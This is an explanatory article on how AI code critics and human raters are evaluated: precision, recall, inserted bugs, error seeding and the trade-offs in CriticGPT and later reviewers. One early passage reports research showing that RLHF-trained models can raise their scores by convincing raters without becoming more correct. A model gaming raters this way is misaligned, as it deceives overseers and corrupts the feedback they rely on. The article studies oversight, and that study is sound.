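# Precision and recall when people and AI critics review code and answers together

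## AI critics, human raters and the two kinds of reviewing error

An AI critic is a language model that reads a task and an answer to it and writes down what is wrong with the answer. The answer may be a summary or an essay, but much of the research concerns computer code, where people can more easily check whether a complaint is right. Companies that train language models can give critics to the workers who rate the models' answers, and software developers use critics to review changes before they go into a product. Any reviewer, human or machine, can miss a real problem or report one that does not exist. A person and a critic working together may reduce one of these errors without reducing the other.

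### How ratings train a model

AI critics were a response to a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a model toward answers that people rate highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people which of several answers to the same request is best, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences by giving each answer a single score. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

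The second step usually takes a simple mathematical form, which bears the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater picks A is one half. Each time a rater picks A over B, training raises r(A) relative to r(B). The formula has no term for whether A is correct, so training relies on the rater's choice instead.

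This is why errors the rater misses get rewarded. Suppose a rater compares two programs. The first has a hidden security hole and a clear, confident explanation, while the second is sound but harder to follow. If the rater overlooks the hole and picks the first program, the reward model will score similar programs higher, and the language model will produce more of them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the correctness that developers want, the ratings that people give under time pressure, and the reward model's scores. Because the scores imitate the ratings, they reflect the raters' weaknesses. People overlook subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A language model can therefore raise its scores by becoming more convincing without becoming more correct. Raters may also make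 the opposite mistake and mark down a correct answer because they cannot follow it, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how people can reliably supervise a model more capable than themselves.

RLHF is now only one part of how developers refine a model. They also train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, and they replace many human ratings with ratings from other models. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs about a dollar or more in 2026, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so they have a reason to make each rating as accurate as they can.

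### The critic as an aid to the rater

The case for critics is that verifying a problem takes less effort than finding one, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) observed of bugs in code in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. With a critic's list, a rater can start by checking specific complaints instead of searching the whole answer for anything that might be wrong.

That help becomes more useful as models improve. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT grows more accurate, its mistakes become more subtle and harder to spot for the people who compare its answers. In response, OpenAI built a critic called CriticGPT from its GPT-4 model. As McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), CriticGPT takes a question and an answer as input and returns a critique, which usually contains several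 comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the answer.

Their main illustration uses a programming exercise from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. GPT-4's answer first converts the path into a full one, which also removes any `..` steps (instructions to go up a directory). It then uses `startswith` to check whether the result begins with `/safedir`, and opens the file if it does.

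The check fails in two ways, although it looks reasonable. It accepts a path such as `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`, which begins with `/safedir` but lies in a different directory. It also accepts the path of a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) inside `/safedir`, even if the link leads to a file elsewhere on the machine.

CriticGPT's comment on this line identified both vulnerabilities and recommended `os.path.commonpath`, a function that compares whole directory names. This fixes only the first, because a symbolic link would still get through unless the program also worked out where the link leads.

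Mistakes of this kind also reach released software. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, some versions of a file server for AI applications could expose files when a path's prefix matched an allowed directory. The entry lists a severity score of 7.3, which is rated "high". Cymulate, a security company, attributed the flaw to a naive prefix check.

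AI critics have since moved well beyond rating chatbot answers. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that an AI reviewer examines every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) at OpenAI. By October 2025, the same system was also handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. They regard CriticGPT as earlier research that shaped their methods but was unsuitable for practical deployment, partly because it dealt with simpler tasks.

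### Precision and recall

Each statement in a critique that a particular thing is wrong is a claim. A true claim describes a problem that exists. A false claim describes one that does not; McAleese and colleagues call this a hallucinated bug. A missed problem is a real fault that no claim in the critique mentions. Two ratios follow from these counts:

precision = true claims / (true claims + false claims)

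recall = problems found / (problems found + missed problems)

Readers can use precision to judge how far to trust a critique's claims, and recall to judge how much it leaves out. The two numerators differ slightly because two true claims about the same fault count twice toward precision but once toward recall.

In this example, a critic makes eight claims about a program with five real problems. Four claims are true, each about a different problem, and four are false. A person then edits the list. The table shows the original critique and three possible edits.

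| Critique | True claims | False claims | Missed problems | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 4 | 4 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Person deletes three false claims | 4 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Person deletes three false claims and, by mistake, one true claim | 3 | 1 | 2 | 75% | 60% |
| Person deletes three false claims and adds the missed problem | 5 | 1 | 0 | 83% | 100% |

Deleting a critic's claims can raise precision a great deal, but it can never raise recall. Each true claim that the person deletes by mistake lowers recall, and recall rises only if the person finds a real problem that the critic missed.

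McAleese and colleagues use precision and recall as an informal analogy for what they measured. Their raters scored whole critiques on seven-point scales instead of counting individual claims. The questions included whether the critique missed any clear and severe problem and whether it contained at least one fake problem. A critique with one false claim could therefore receive the same score on the second question as a critique with six.

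### Nitpicks are a separate matter

Some true claims are not worth making. Google's guide for code reviewers suggests the label "Nit" for a minor point that the author should technically fix but that will not make much difference. OpenAI defines nitpicks as small, unhelpful complaints. Trębacz and colleagues add that such comments can do net harm because a developer has to spend time on them. They give the example of pointing out a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook.

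A false claim can lead a rater to mark down a good answer, or a developer to "fix" code that already works, while a nitpick mostly wastes the reader's attention. Removing a nitpick can still lower a critique's precision, because nitpicks count as true claims. Suppose one of the four true claims in the table's second row is a nitpick about a variable name. If the person deletes it, the critique becomes more useful, but its precision falls from 80% to 75%.

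A single comment can contain both a quibble and a false claim. In the file-path example, CriticGPT objected that the program opens files only for reading, which ignores users who might want to write to them. The exercise did not require writing, so this is a quibble at most. The same comment also warned against opening files "without a specific mode", although the line does specify one. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstated the severity of the other issues in this program.

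A second example from McAleese and colleagues contains a clearer false claim. CriticGPT made two specific complaints about an encryption function written by a person. The first was that the code discards the authentication tag, the value that lets a recipient detect tampering. Perry and colleagues treat this omission as a security mistake. The second was that the code imports its encryption library under the wrong name. McAleese and colleagues say at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, and the complaint about the import is the obvious candidate.

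Studies count nitpicks differently. McAleese and colleagues asked about nitpicks and fake problems in separate questions and counted both against a critique. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI code reviewers, counts constructive style suggestions as valid and includes them in a "usefulness rate". A remark about a variable name could therefore count against a critic in the first study and in its favor in the second. Figures for "precision" from different studies are comparable only if the studies treated such remarks the same way.

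### Why recall is hard to measure

To measure precision, someone has to check each claim in the critique. This can be slow, and the checker may be unable to tell whether an obscure claim is right, but the number of claims is finite. Measuring recall also requires knowing how many real problems the code has, and for ordinary code nobody knows that. If the program in the table had ten problems instead of five, the critic's recall would drop from 80% to 40% even if its critique stayed the same.

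Pereira and colleagues ran into this difficulty with real software. They took bugs that users of open-source Python projects had reported and developers had fixed, traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it, and gave that pull request to AI reviewers. Each case therefore has one known defect but may have others that nobody has labelled, so they report a "known-defect detection rate" instead of recall. This is the share of cases in which at least one comment identifies the known defect. If a reviewer finds a second, equally serious bug in the same pull request, they count that comment as a valid suggestion, and it does not raise the rate.

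Trębacz and colleagues describe the same limit in a test of their own reviewer. The test used only issues that people had already identified, so when the reviewer raises a new one, a person has to check whether it is right. This matters a good deal for comparing people with critics, because such a test provides little information about the problems people tend to overlook, which are the ones a critic would be most valuable for finding.

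Researchers mainly get around this difficulty by inserting bugs into code themselves, so they know at least some of what a reviewer should find.

### What is the person for?

In the CriticGPT study, people who edited the critic's list produced critiques with fewer false claims than the critic made alone. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than the critic's own.

Even if the person adds no detections, removing false claims may be valuable in itself, because OpenAI concedes that its trainers sometimes mislabel answers after reading a hallucinated bug. The person may also detect problems that don't show up in the total. If a reviewer adds one real problem to the critic's list and wrongly deletes another, recall doesn't change.

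## How inserted bugs are used to measure what reviewers catch

Researchers who insert a bug into code know what a reviewer should find, so they can check whether a critique mentions it. McAleese and colleagues call this "tampering" and used it to test CriticGPT and to produce the large majority of its training data. Such a test shows less about how a reviewer would handle errors that models and programmers make on their own, and it doesn't measure the reviewer's false claims.

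### Tampering, step by step

A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote in reply to a real request, inserts a subtle bug, and then writes an explanation of the bug as if they had just caught it in code review. This explanation becomes the reference for judging critiques.

Next, the contractor runs an AI critic on the altered code. Because a language model's output varies between runs, the critic may mention the bug in one critique and miss it in another. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to verify that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three critiques. They did not strictly enforce this rule, but they report that the procedure made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for the critics and for the research team. They also replaced the critic twice during the project, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

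The one-in-three rule mainly screens out bugs that the critic finds almost every time. If the critic mentions a bug with probability p in each sample, and the three samples are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − p³. A bug that the critic finds nine times in ten therefore has a 27% chance of passing, and a bug that it finds half the time has an 88% chance.

Finally, the same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth is a "gold critique" made from the contractor's own bug descriptions. Contractors tended to rate their own work more generously than independent raters did. In the evaluations, no contractor rated a critique they had written, and the raters did not know who or what had written each one.

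Inserting bugs took McAleese and colleagues more work than collecting critiques of unaltered answers would have, but unaltered answers make it harder to measure what reviewers catch. Many contain no severe bug, so comparing critiques of them shows little about who can find one. Raters may also be unable to check an obscure claim, or may fail to notice an important problem that every critique missed.

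### How raters score a critique

Raters answer six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7. On all but the last, 4 means "I'm unsure".

| Question | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it point out the known bug? (critique-bug inclusion) | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Does it miss any clear and severe problem? (comprehensiveness) | Problems missing | All problems mentioned |
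| Does it have at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it have at least one fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it compared with the others? | The worst | The best |

If the contractor inserted several bugs, raters answer the first question separately for each.

Raters see the critiques side by side because their scores are more consistent within one comparison than across many. A critique with a 2 for comprehensiveness beats one with a 1, even though both are poor. McAleese and colleagues summarize these wins as Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. If reviewers A and B have scores R(A) and R(B), the estimated probability that a rater prefers A's critique is

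1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)).

A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time. The lead alone shows which reviewer did better, but not what share of the bugs either one found.

Two raters agree more often about whether a critique includes a particular bug (critique-bug inclusion) than about whether it is comprehensive or contains nitpicks. To judge inclusion, they only have to compare the critique with a written description of the bug. To judge comprehensiveness, they also have to search the code for other severe problems. To judge nitpicks, they have to decide what is worth mentioning, and reasonable people differ on that.

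A reference bug also helps raters agree on which of two critiques is better overall. McAleese and colleagues found that raters often disagreed about critiques of ordinary low-rated code, but agreed significantly more when the code had an inserted bug and a description of it. The description lets a rater quickly tell a critique that caught a serious error from one that merely reads well. Raters can still agree and be wrong, since two raters who rely on the same description can both overlook a second bug that it doesn't cover.

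This consistency seems to matter for training. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unaltered code, the critics did much worse in automated tests on both inserted and human-detected bugs. The researchers suspect that disagreement among raters led to a worse reward model.

### Who chose the bugs

The CriticGPT study also used a second set of bugs, called human-detected bugs. These came from programming answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. The errors were natural, meaning a model made them on its own.

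Both sets of bugs favor people over AI critics. Contractors selected the inserted bugs partly because a critic could miss them, and the human-detected set contains only bugs that a person noticed.

The two sets of bugs also differ in difficulty and severity. McAleese and colleagues report that people's critiques were more often comprehensive for human-detected bugs than for inserted ones, so the human-detected bugs were easier to catch. Raters judged the inserted bugs more severe on average. A difference in scores between the two sets could therefore reflect the bugs' origin, difficulty or severity.

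CriticGPT trained mostly on inserted bugs, which gave it an advantage on them. Compared with ChatGPT, one version of CriticGPT did better on inserted bugs than on human-detected ones. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the bugs contractors inserted. A high score on inserted bugs can therefore partly reflect familiarity with the kinds of bugs contractors tend to write.

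Editing may also leave traces. A contractor might change the style of a line or leave behind an unused variable, and a critic could learn to look for such signs instead of the error. To check for this, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers on pairs of good and bad code to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. Small models did poorly, and performance improved smoothly with model size. This is reasonable evidence against an obvious giveaway, but it does not show that the inserted bugs resemble natural ones.

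In other tests, small clues have made a large difference. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in short Python functions and had AI models review each function five times without a specification. Claude found all the textbook bugs in every run, such as an off-by-one error in splitting a list into pages. Its results varied much more for bugs that break a rule specific to one field. One function interpolated interest rates in a straight line, but bond markets conventionally interpolate the logarithms of those rates. Claude missed this in all five runs and instead questioned whether the input was sorted.

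In the first version of this test, the functions' descriptions stated the rule that the code broke, so Claude only had to compare the code with the description. Zietsman rewrote the descriptions and ran the test again. In a later experiment with four AI reviewers, one function imported but never used a Python tool for time intervals. Without the import, Amazon's reviewer caught the bug in two of five runs, down from five of five.

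One function broke a rule on the order of hospital diagnosis codes, and none of the four reviewers found the violation in any of their 20 attempts. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jets and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap every time, while Claude described the wrong figures as the official ones every time. Zietsman designed these bugs to be hard to see without specialist knowledge, so the results do not show how common such bugs are, only that whoever picks the bugs can push a detection rate anywhere from 0% to 100%.

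### Lists of natural bugs

Researchers can avoid inserting bugs by using errors that developers later fixed, as Pereira and colleagues did. They kept only the 584 defects that a reviewer could reasonably detect, yet even the strongest AI reviewers found only about a third of them. The commercial product Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%.

A list of bugs that maintainers later fixed has a selection problem similar to that of human-detected bugs. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had AI agents search the old code. At most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched a bug on the list.

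More than nine findings in ten matched no bug on the list, but the list is incomplete, and most of the unmatched findings were real. A panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of a sample of them as real bugs. In a separate check, a human grader agreed with the panel on 93% of the findings for which both gave a definite verdict.

The agents found a different mix of bugs from the ones the maintainers fixed. Local faults such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes, while incomplete handling of inputs made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect finder of the bugs that maintainers would eventually fix would match the list of maintainers' fixes only 26–47% of the time, because many of those bugs had not been fixed yet. The list also contains errors. The researchers checked 100 entries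 by hand and rejected 12.

### Error seeding and the bugs that remain

Software engineers were inserting bugs into programs long before there were AI critics. They wanted to estimate how many unknown bugs a program still had, a more ambitious aim than measuring recall. H. D. Mills of IBM proposed the method, called error seeding, around 1970. It is based on a technique from wildlife research, where biologists estimate the size of an animal population by releasing marked animals and counting how many turn up in a later catch.

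*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, sets out the calculation. Let t be the number of seeded bugs and N the total number of bugs after seeding. A tester who does not know which bugs are seeded finds s bugs, of which c turn out to be seeded. If seeded and original bugs are equally easy to find, the tester's catch should contain about the same proportion of seeded bugs as the whole program:

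c / s ≈ t / N, so N ≈ s × t / c.

In the report's example, a program has 80 original bugs and an engineer seeds 20 more. The tester finds 25 bugs, including 6 seeded ones. The estimated total is 25 × 20 / 6, or about 83. Subtracting the 20 seeded bugs leaves about 63 original ones. The tester has already found 19 of those, so about 44 should remain, but 61 actually do.

Part of the error comes from small numbers. If the tester had found 5 seeded bugs instead of 6, the estimate would have been 80, the correct number. With 4, it would have been 105. More trials reduce this problem, but they can't correct a wrong assumption about which bugs are easy to find.

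Yip (1995), in *Estimating the Number of Errors In a System Using a Martingale Approach*, states the usual assumption that seeded bugs behave like a random sample of the real ones. The estimate comes out too high if the seeded bugs are harder to find than the real ones, and too low if they are easier. Suppose a tester finds 40 of the 80 real bugs but only 5 of the 20 seeded ones. The formula then gives 45 × 20 / 5 = 180 bugs in total, of which 160 are real, twice the true number.

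Yip's method allows inserted and naturally occurring bugs to have different detection rates, but the user must already know the ratio between those rates, which is usually in doubt.

A variant of the method needs no seeded bugs. Two people search the same program separately, and the number of bugs they both find replaces c. A person and an AI critic could do the same. If one reviewer finds 20 bugs, the other finds 25 and they share 5, the estimated total is 20 × 25 / 5 = 100. According to the 1977 report, reviewers who use different techniques will share too few bugs, which makes the estimate too high. This is a serious concern when pairing a person with an AI critic, because AI agents and maintainers chose their bugs so differently in the work of Paina and colleagues.

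Studies of critics mostly report what share of the inserted bugs a reviewer found, without estimating how many other bugs remain. Anyone who treats that share as the reviewer's recall on ordinary code is assuming, as Mills did, that inserted bugs are as easy to find as natural ones. That assumption is doubtful, because in the CriticGPT study the inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than the natural ones in the comparison set.

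### Measuring false claims

Critique-bug inclusion measures only recall. A critique that names the inserted bug gets full marks on this measure even if all its other claims are false. A useful critique can get the lowest mark if it misses the inserted bug but finds an error the model made on its own.

The question about fake problems is whether a critique contains at least one, so the answer depends on both the number of claims and how reliable each one is. If each claim has a 0.1 probability of being false, independently of the others, the chance that a critique with n claims has at least one false claim is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 19% for two claims, 34% for four and 57% for eight, even though 90% of claims are true on average in every case.

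A person could therefore improve this score without exercising any judgment. Deleting two of a critic's four claims at random lowers the chance of including a false claim from 34% to 19%, but expected precision stays at 90% and half of the true claims are lost on average. In the part of CriticGPT's training data that included critiques by both models and people, model critiques averaged 310 tokens (words or parts of words) and human ones 126. When human–critic teams produce fewer critiques with false claims than the critic alone, some of the improvement may come from making fewer claims. Counting and checking individual claims would separate this effect from any gain in precision.

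Saunders and colleagues asked writers to produce some summaries that were clearly wrong, but whose flaws would take a reader a long time to find. A summary might contradict a hard-to-find part of the text or leave out an important but easily overlooked detail. Each writer also wrote down the intended criticism, usually just one. Other people then looked for flaws, either alone or with up to eight critiques from a model. Afterwards the writer checked whether these readers had found the intended flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid.

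People found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's help, compared with 27% without it. Writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so precision hardly changed. People with help wrote more criticisms, averaging 0.96 valid ones per summary instead of 0.62. These figures imply that invalid criticisms also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Asking only whether there was at least one false claim would probably have made the help look harmful to accuracy, despite the similar precision.

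The experiment has two limits. The writers were judging criticisms of their own work, and they had a particular flaw in mind. The experiment also compared people with and without help, so it doesn't show how many of the intended flaws the model's unedited critiques would have covered. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the person added anything to recall.

### Controls without defects

Another way to measure false alarms is to include code with no planted defect. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) does this for a system in which AI agents write their own tools for analyzing X-ray observations. Each new tool must pass automatic checks and then a review by another AI model. Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the toolkit, including invented data, confusion between degrees and radians, and tests that could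 never fail. The benchmark also had 69 changes without a planted defect as controls.

The automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects, and 47 reached the review. Zhou compared eight models in the reviewer's role. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 controls, which were good changes. The model that caught 46 defects also rejected 40 controls, and it would have looked nearly perfect if the test had included only defects.

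A reviewer's precision also depends on how many of the changes in the test have defects. That model rejected 86 changes, and 46 of the rejections, or 53%, were correct. If only one change in ten had a defect and the model's two error rates stayed the same, about 16% of its rejections would be correct. Precision can therefore be much higher in a benchmark where nearly half the changes have defects than in everyday use.

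However, these controls were not flawless. Every wrongful rejection by the three GPT models included an objection that the tests were inadequate, and most of the objections pointed to real weaknesses in the tests or the code. The number of wrongly rejected controls is therefore an upper limit on how often the reviewer was mistaken. Eleven of the planted errors came from objections that the system's AI reviewer had raised in earlier work, so, like human-detected bugs, they were errors that a reviewer had already shown it could catch.

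A reviewer can also reject a defective change for the wrong reason. Zhou had a language model read the reasons given for rejecting defective changes, and it found that 44 of the top model's 46 rejections named the planted defect. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to long answers on medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts marked each answer as correct or identified its errors. An AI reviewer gets one score for telling flawed answers from correct ones and another for naming the error that the expert named. In one subset, every argument reaches the right verdict about a program but misidentifies what is wrong with it.

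Researchers can plant false claims as well as bugs. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, made 12 real claims about code false by changing a small detail in each, such as the location of the problem or a quantity. An AI scorer rejected all 12 and accepted 11 of 12 real claims that Kwon had left unchanged. The same test could measure how many false claims and how many true ones people remove when they edit a critic's list.

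### Repeated reviews of the same bug

Inserting good bugs takes time, so researchers often have a model review each bug several times. This can make a small test look larger than it is. Kwon planted defects in eight files and ran each version of an AI review system three times per file, for 24 attempts per version. A version that made one pass found the defect in 14 attempts, while one that made a second pass to revise its own list found it in 22.

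If the 24 attempts were independent, a gap this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.017, below the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance). But the attempts come in clusters of three, and a system that finds a bug once will often find it again. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and version, the system found the bug either every time or never.

Kwon therefore treated each file as a single unit. The two versions tied on three files, and the two-pass version did better on the other five. If neither version were better, the chance that all five differences would favor the same version would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, so the result is no longer significant. A comparison with an outside review tool went from p = 0.019 to 0.109. Kwon had made four comparisons in total, and correcting for that alone raised both of the original p-values to 0.068.

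The second pass may still help, but eight files are too few to tell. According to Kwon, a follow-up would need roughly 12 to 25 files, depending on the size of the effect, and repeating the test more times would not make up for having too few files. Results also varied widely between runs by chance. Two versions had identical instructions for the first pass, but one found the defect in 15 of 24 attempts in that pass and the other in 20.

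The same caution applies to the 100 reviews in Zietsman's last experiment, which covered only five bugs. Recchia and colleagues allow for clustering when they calculate the uncertainty of their scores. In their law dataset, for instance, the 522 sentences experts annotated come from just 40 answers.

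## Why critics that catch more bugs also make more false claims

Some of a critic's complaints are much more likely to be right than others, and a longer critique includes more of the doubtful ones. Throughout the CriticGPT project, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or a false claim. Models that made more false claims also caught more of both the inserted bugs and the ones people had detected.

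### What a longer list adds

Suppose a critic has five possible complaints about a program, each about a different problem. They have a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% chance of being true, independently of one another. The table shows what happens as the critic includes more of them.

| Complaints included | Expected true claims | Expected false claims | Expected precision | Chance of at least one false claim |
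|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best two | 1.6 | 0.4 | 80% | 37% |
| Best three | 2.1 | 0.9 | 70% | 69% |
| All five | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% | 99% |

On average, the last two complaints add 0.4 true claims and 1.6 false ones. They still raise expected recall, so a critic that aims only to catch everything should list all five. The point at which a critic stops listing complaints is called its operating point, and it reflects the chosen balance between missing problems and making false claims.

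Moving the critic's operating point reduces either missed bugs or false claims but increases the other. To reduce both, the critic has to get better at telling true complaints from false ones. For instance, if it could test each complaint by running the program, it could list only the true ones.

Contractors working alone caught fewer inserted bugs than the models did. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and less because they lacked domain knowledge or because the bugs were difficult.

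### How CriticGPT chooses among 28 critiques

OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF, using a reward model that predicts how contractors would rank different critiques of the same answer.

McAleese and colleagues added a search that runs each time the trained critic reviews an answer. They call it Force Sampling Beam Search, and it works as follows:

1. The search starts a critique with the marker that opens a quoted passage. This forces the critic to quote part of the answer and comment on it. The critic does this four times, which gives four different critiques.
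2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search removes the end of each surviving critique, including any closing paragraph that quotes nothing, and adds another opening marker. The critic now has to make a new comment at the point where it had stopped. It writes four continuations of each critique, or eight in all.
4. The search again keeps the best two and extends them, until it has completed four rounds.
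5. The search picks a winner from the critiques of all four rounds, so a short critique from the first round can still win.

The first round produces four critiques and each later round produces eight, for a total of 28. In general, with n continuations at a time, k survivors per round and d rounds, the number of critiques is

n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28.

The winner is the critique with the highest value of

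reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

The length modifier sets how much reward-model score the search will give up for one more quoted passage. In the made-up example below, three of the 28 critiques concern a program with five real problems, and each quoted passage comes with one claim. The winner at each setting is in bold.

| Critique | Quoted passages | True claims | False claims | Reward-model score | Total, modifier 0 | Total, modifier 0.2 | Total, modifier 0.4 |
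|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 2.3 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | **2.5** |

A wins if the modifier is below 0.15, B wins if it is between 0.15 and 0.3, and C wins if it is above 0.3. As the winner changes from A to B to C, recall rises from 40% to 60% to 80%, while precision falls from 100% to 75% to 67%.

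The formula relies on the reward model to give lower scores to critiques with false claims, but raters sometimes believe those claims. A critic forced to keep commenting may also run out of valid points and make false ones.

### The trade-off curve

McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier. With CriticGPT, these gave critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages, and the standard version uses the setting that averages four. Contractors rated the critiques on human-detected bugs. Across the settings, more comprehensive critiques also contained more spurious claims. A developer can choose any of these settings without retraining the critic. Human–critic teams made fewer spurious claims than the critic alone at the same level of comprehensiveness.

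The same search also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they never became very precise. Even at the shortest setting, they averaged four quoted passages. The available trade-offs between comprehensiveness and precision therefore depend on the critic.

Without the search, CriticGPT was more precise than ChatGPT but could be less comprehensive on bugs that humans had detected. McAleese and colleagues suggest this was because reinforcement learning had made CriticGPT more conservative, so it left out more of its doubtful complaints, and because ChatGPT had received considerably more training.

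To separate these effects, the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT with amounts of data and computing closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT without the search had both higher precision and higher recall than this version. Training a model as a critic can therefore improve both, even though the comparison with the full ChatGPT seemed to show that it made the model more cautious.

The reward model's scores can also help decide which answers to review again. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, most of which was not code, and prioritized answers whose critiques scored highly. This raised the chance of catching a problem and lowered the rate of false claims. Prioritizing answers this way makes better use of reviewers' time, but problems in answers that nobody reviews again stay in the data.

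### Instructions, repository access and code execution

Trębacz and colleagues drew a similar curve in December 2025 for the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They varied its written instructions instead of a length modifier, from "only output the most critical and certain breaking issues" to "share as many ...". Moving from the first instruction to the second raised recall but lowered precision, as in the CriticGPT study. But the newer model, GPT-5.1-Codex, had higher precision and recall than GPT-5, even when GPT-5 had access to the repository (the project's full set of files).

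Many earlier AI reviewers saw only the diff, the list of lines that a change adds or removes. With the diff alone, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the rest of the repository and run the code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. A version trained specifically for code review did even better.

Letting a critic search the repository and run code can reduce both missed bugs and false claims. Suppose a change adds a function that divides by the length of a list. A critic that sees only the diff has to guess whether the list will ever be empty. If it can search the repository, it can check whether any other code passes in an empty list, and it can run the function to confirm the crash. These checks can either support the complaint or show that it is false.

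In OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced software engineers rated review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects for correctness and importance. These ratings are good evidence about false claims and nitpicks but weaker on recall, because there was no list of known problems in the code.

A critic that can run code may still not run the code it is reviewing. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent 300 short Python programs to accept or reject. The agent ran commands in 171 of the reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that. A successful run of the fix didn't show that the original was broken. The agent caught all 157 buggy programs but also rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct.

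### A second pass over the review

A critic can also review its own critique before anyone else reads it. The effect seems to depend on what the critic tries to do in this second pass.

In *CR-Bench*, the first version of their benchmark, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared single reviews with reviews that an agent revised several times. The revision instructions told the agent to look for bugs it had missed. Pereira and colleagues concluded that this pressure increased the noise (wrong, irrelevant or insignificant comments), while a single review missed some bugs.

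In a later study with four models and a new evaluation, Pereira and colleagues found instead that revision raised both the detection rate and the share of useful comments for every model. Detection rose by 7 to 13 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, depending on which AI judge scored the comments. For GPT-5.2 it rose by 3 to 6 points, too little to rule out chance.

After revision, the two models detected almost the same share of known defects, about 33%, but GPT-5-mini's share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower. Like a cautious reviewer, Gemini Code Assist made mostly useful comments (78%) but found very few of the known defects.

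A review system can use a separate check to remove bad comments. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares a system that has an independent module for reconsidering comments with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, across 12 combinations of system and model. Two of the Claude Code combinations had the highest recall, 23–29%, but only 7–8% precision. The system with the checking module had 12–20% recall and 25–38% precision.

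A developer would therefore read about 13 comments from the high-recall combinations to find one that matched a known issue, compared with three or four from the system with the checking module. Counting every unmatched comment as wrong, as these figures do, probably understates precision in both cases.

Some of this difference is a tradeoff between precision and recall, since the more precise system also found fewer issues. But some combinations with the checking module had both higher precision and higher recall than Claude Code with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had 16% precision and 13% recall.

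### More time to think

Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computation the Codex reviewer could use. They tested it on problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. More computation mainly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. The reviewer found more of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex's code, and reducing computation hurt its performance more on Codex's code.

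The choice of problems may partly explain why extra computation raised recall so little. If an earlier model had already found a problem, a newer model from the same company could probably find it with little computation.

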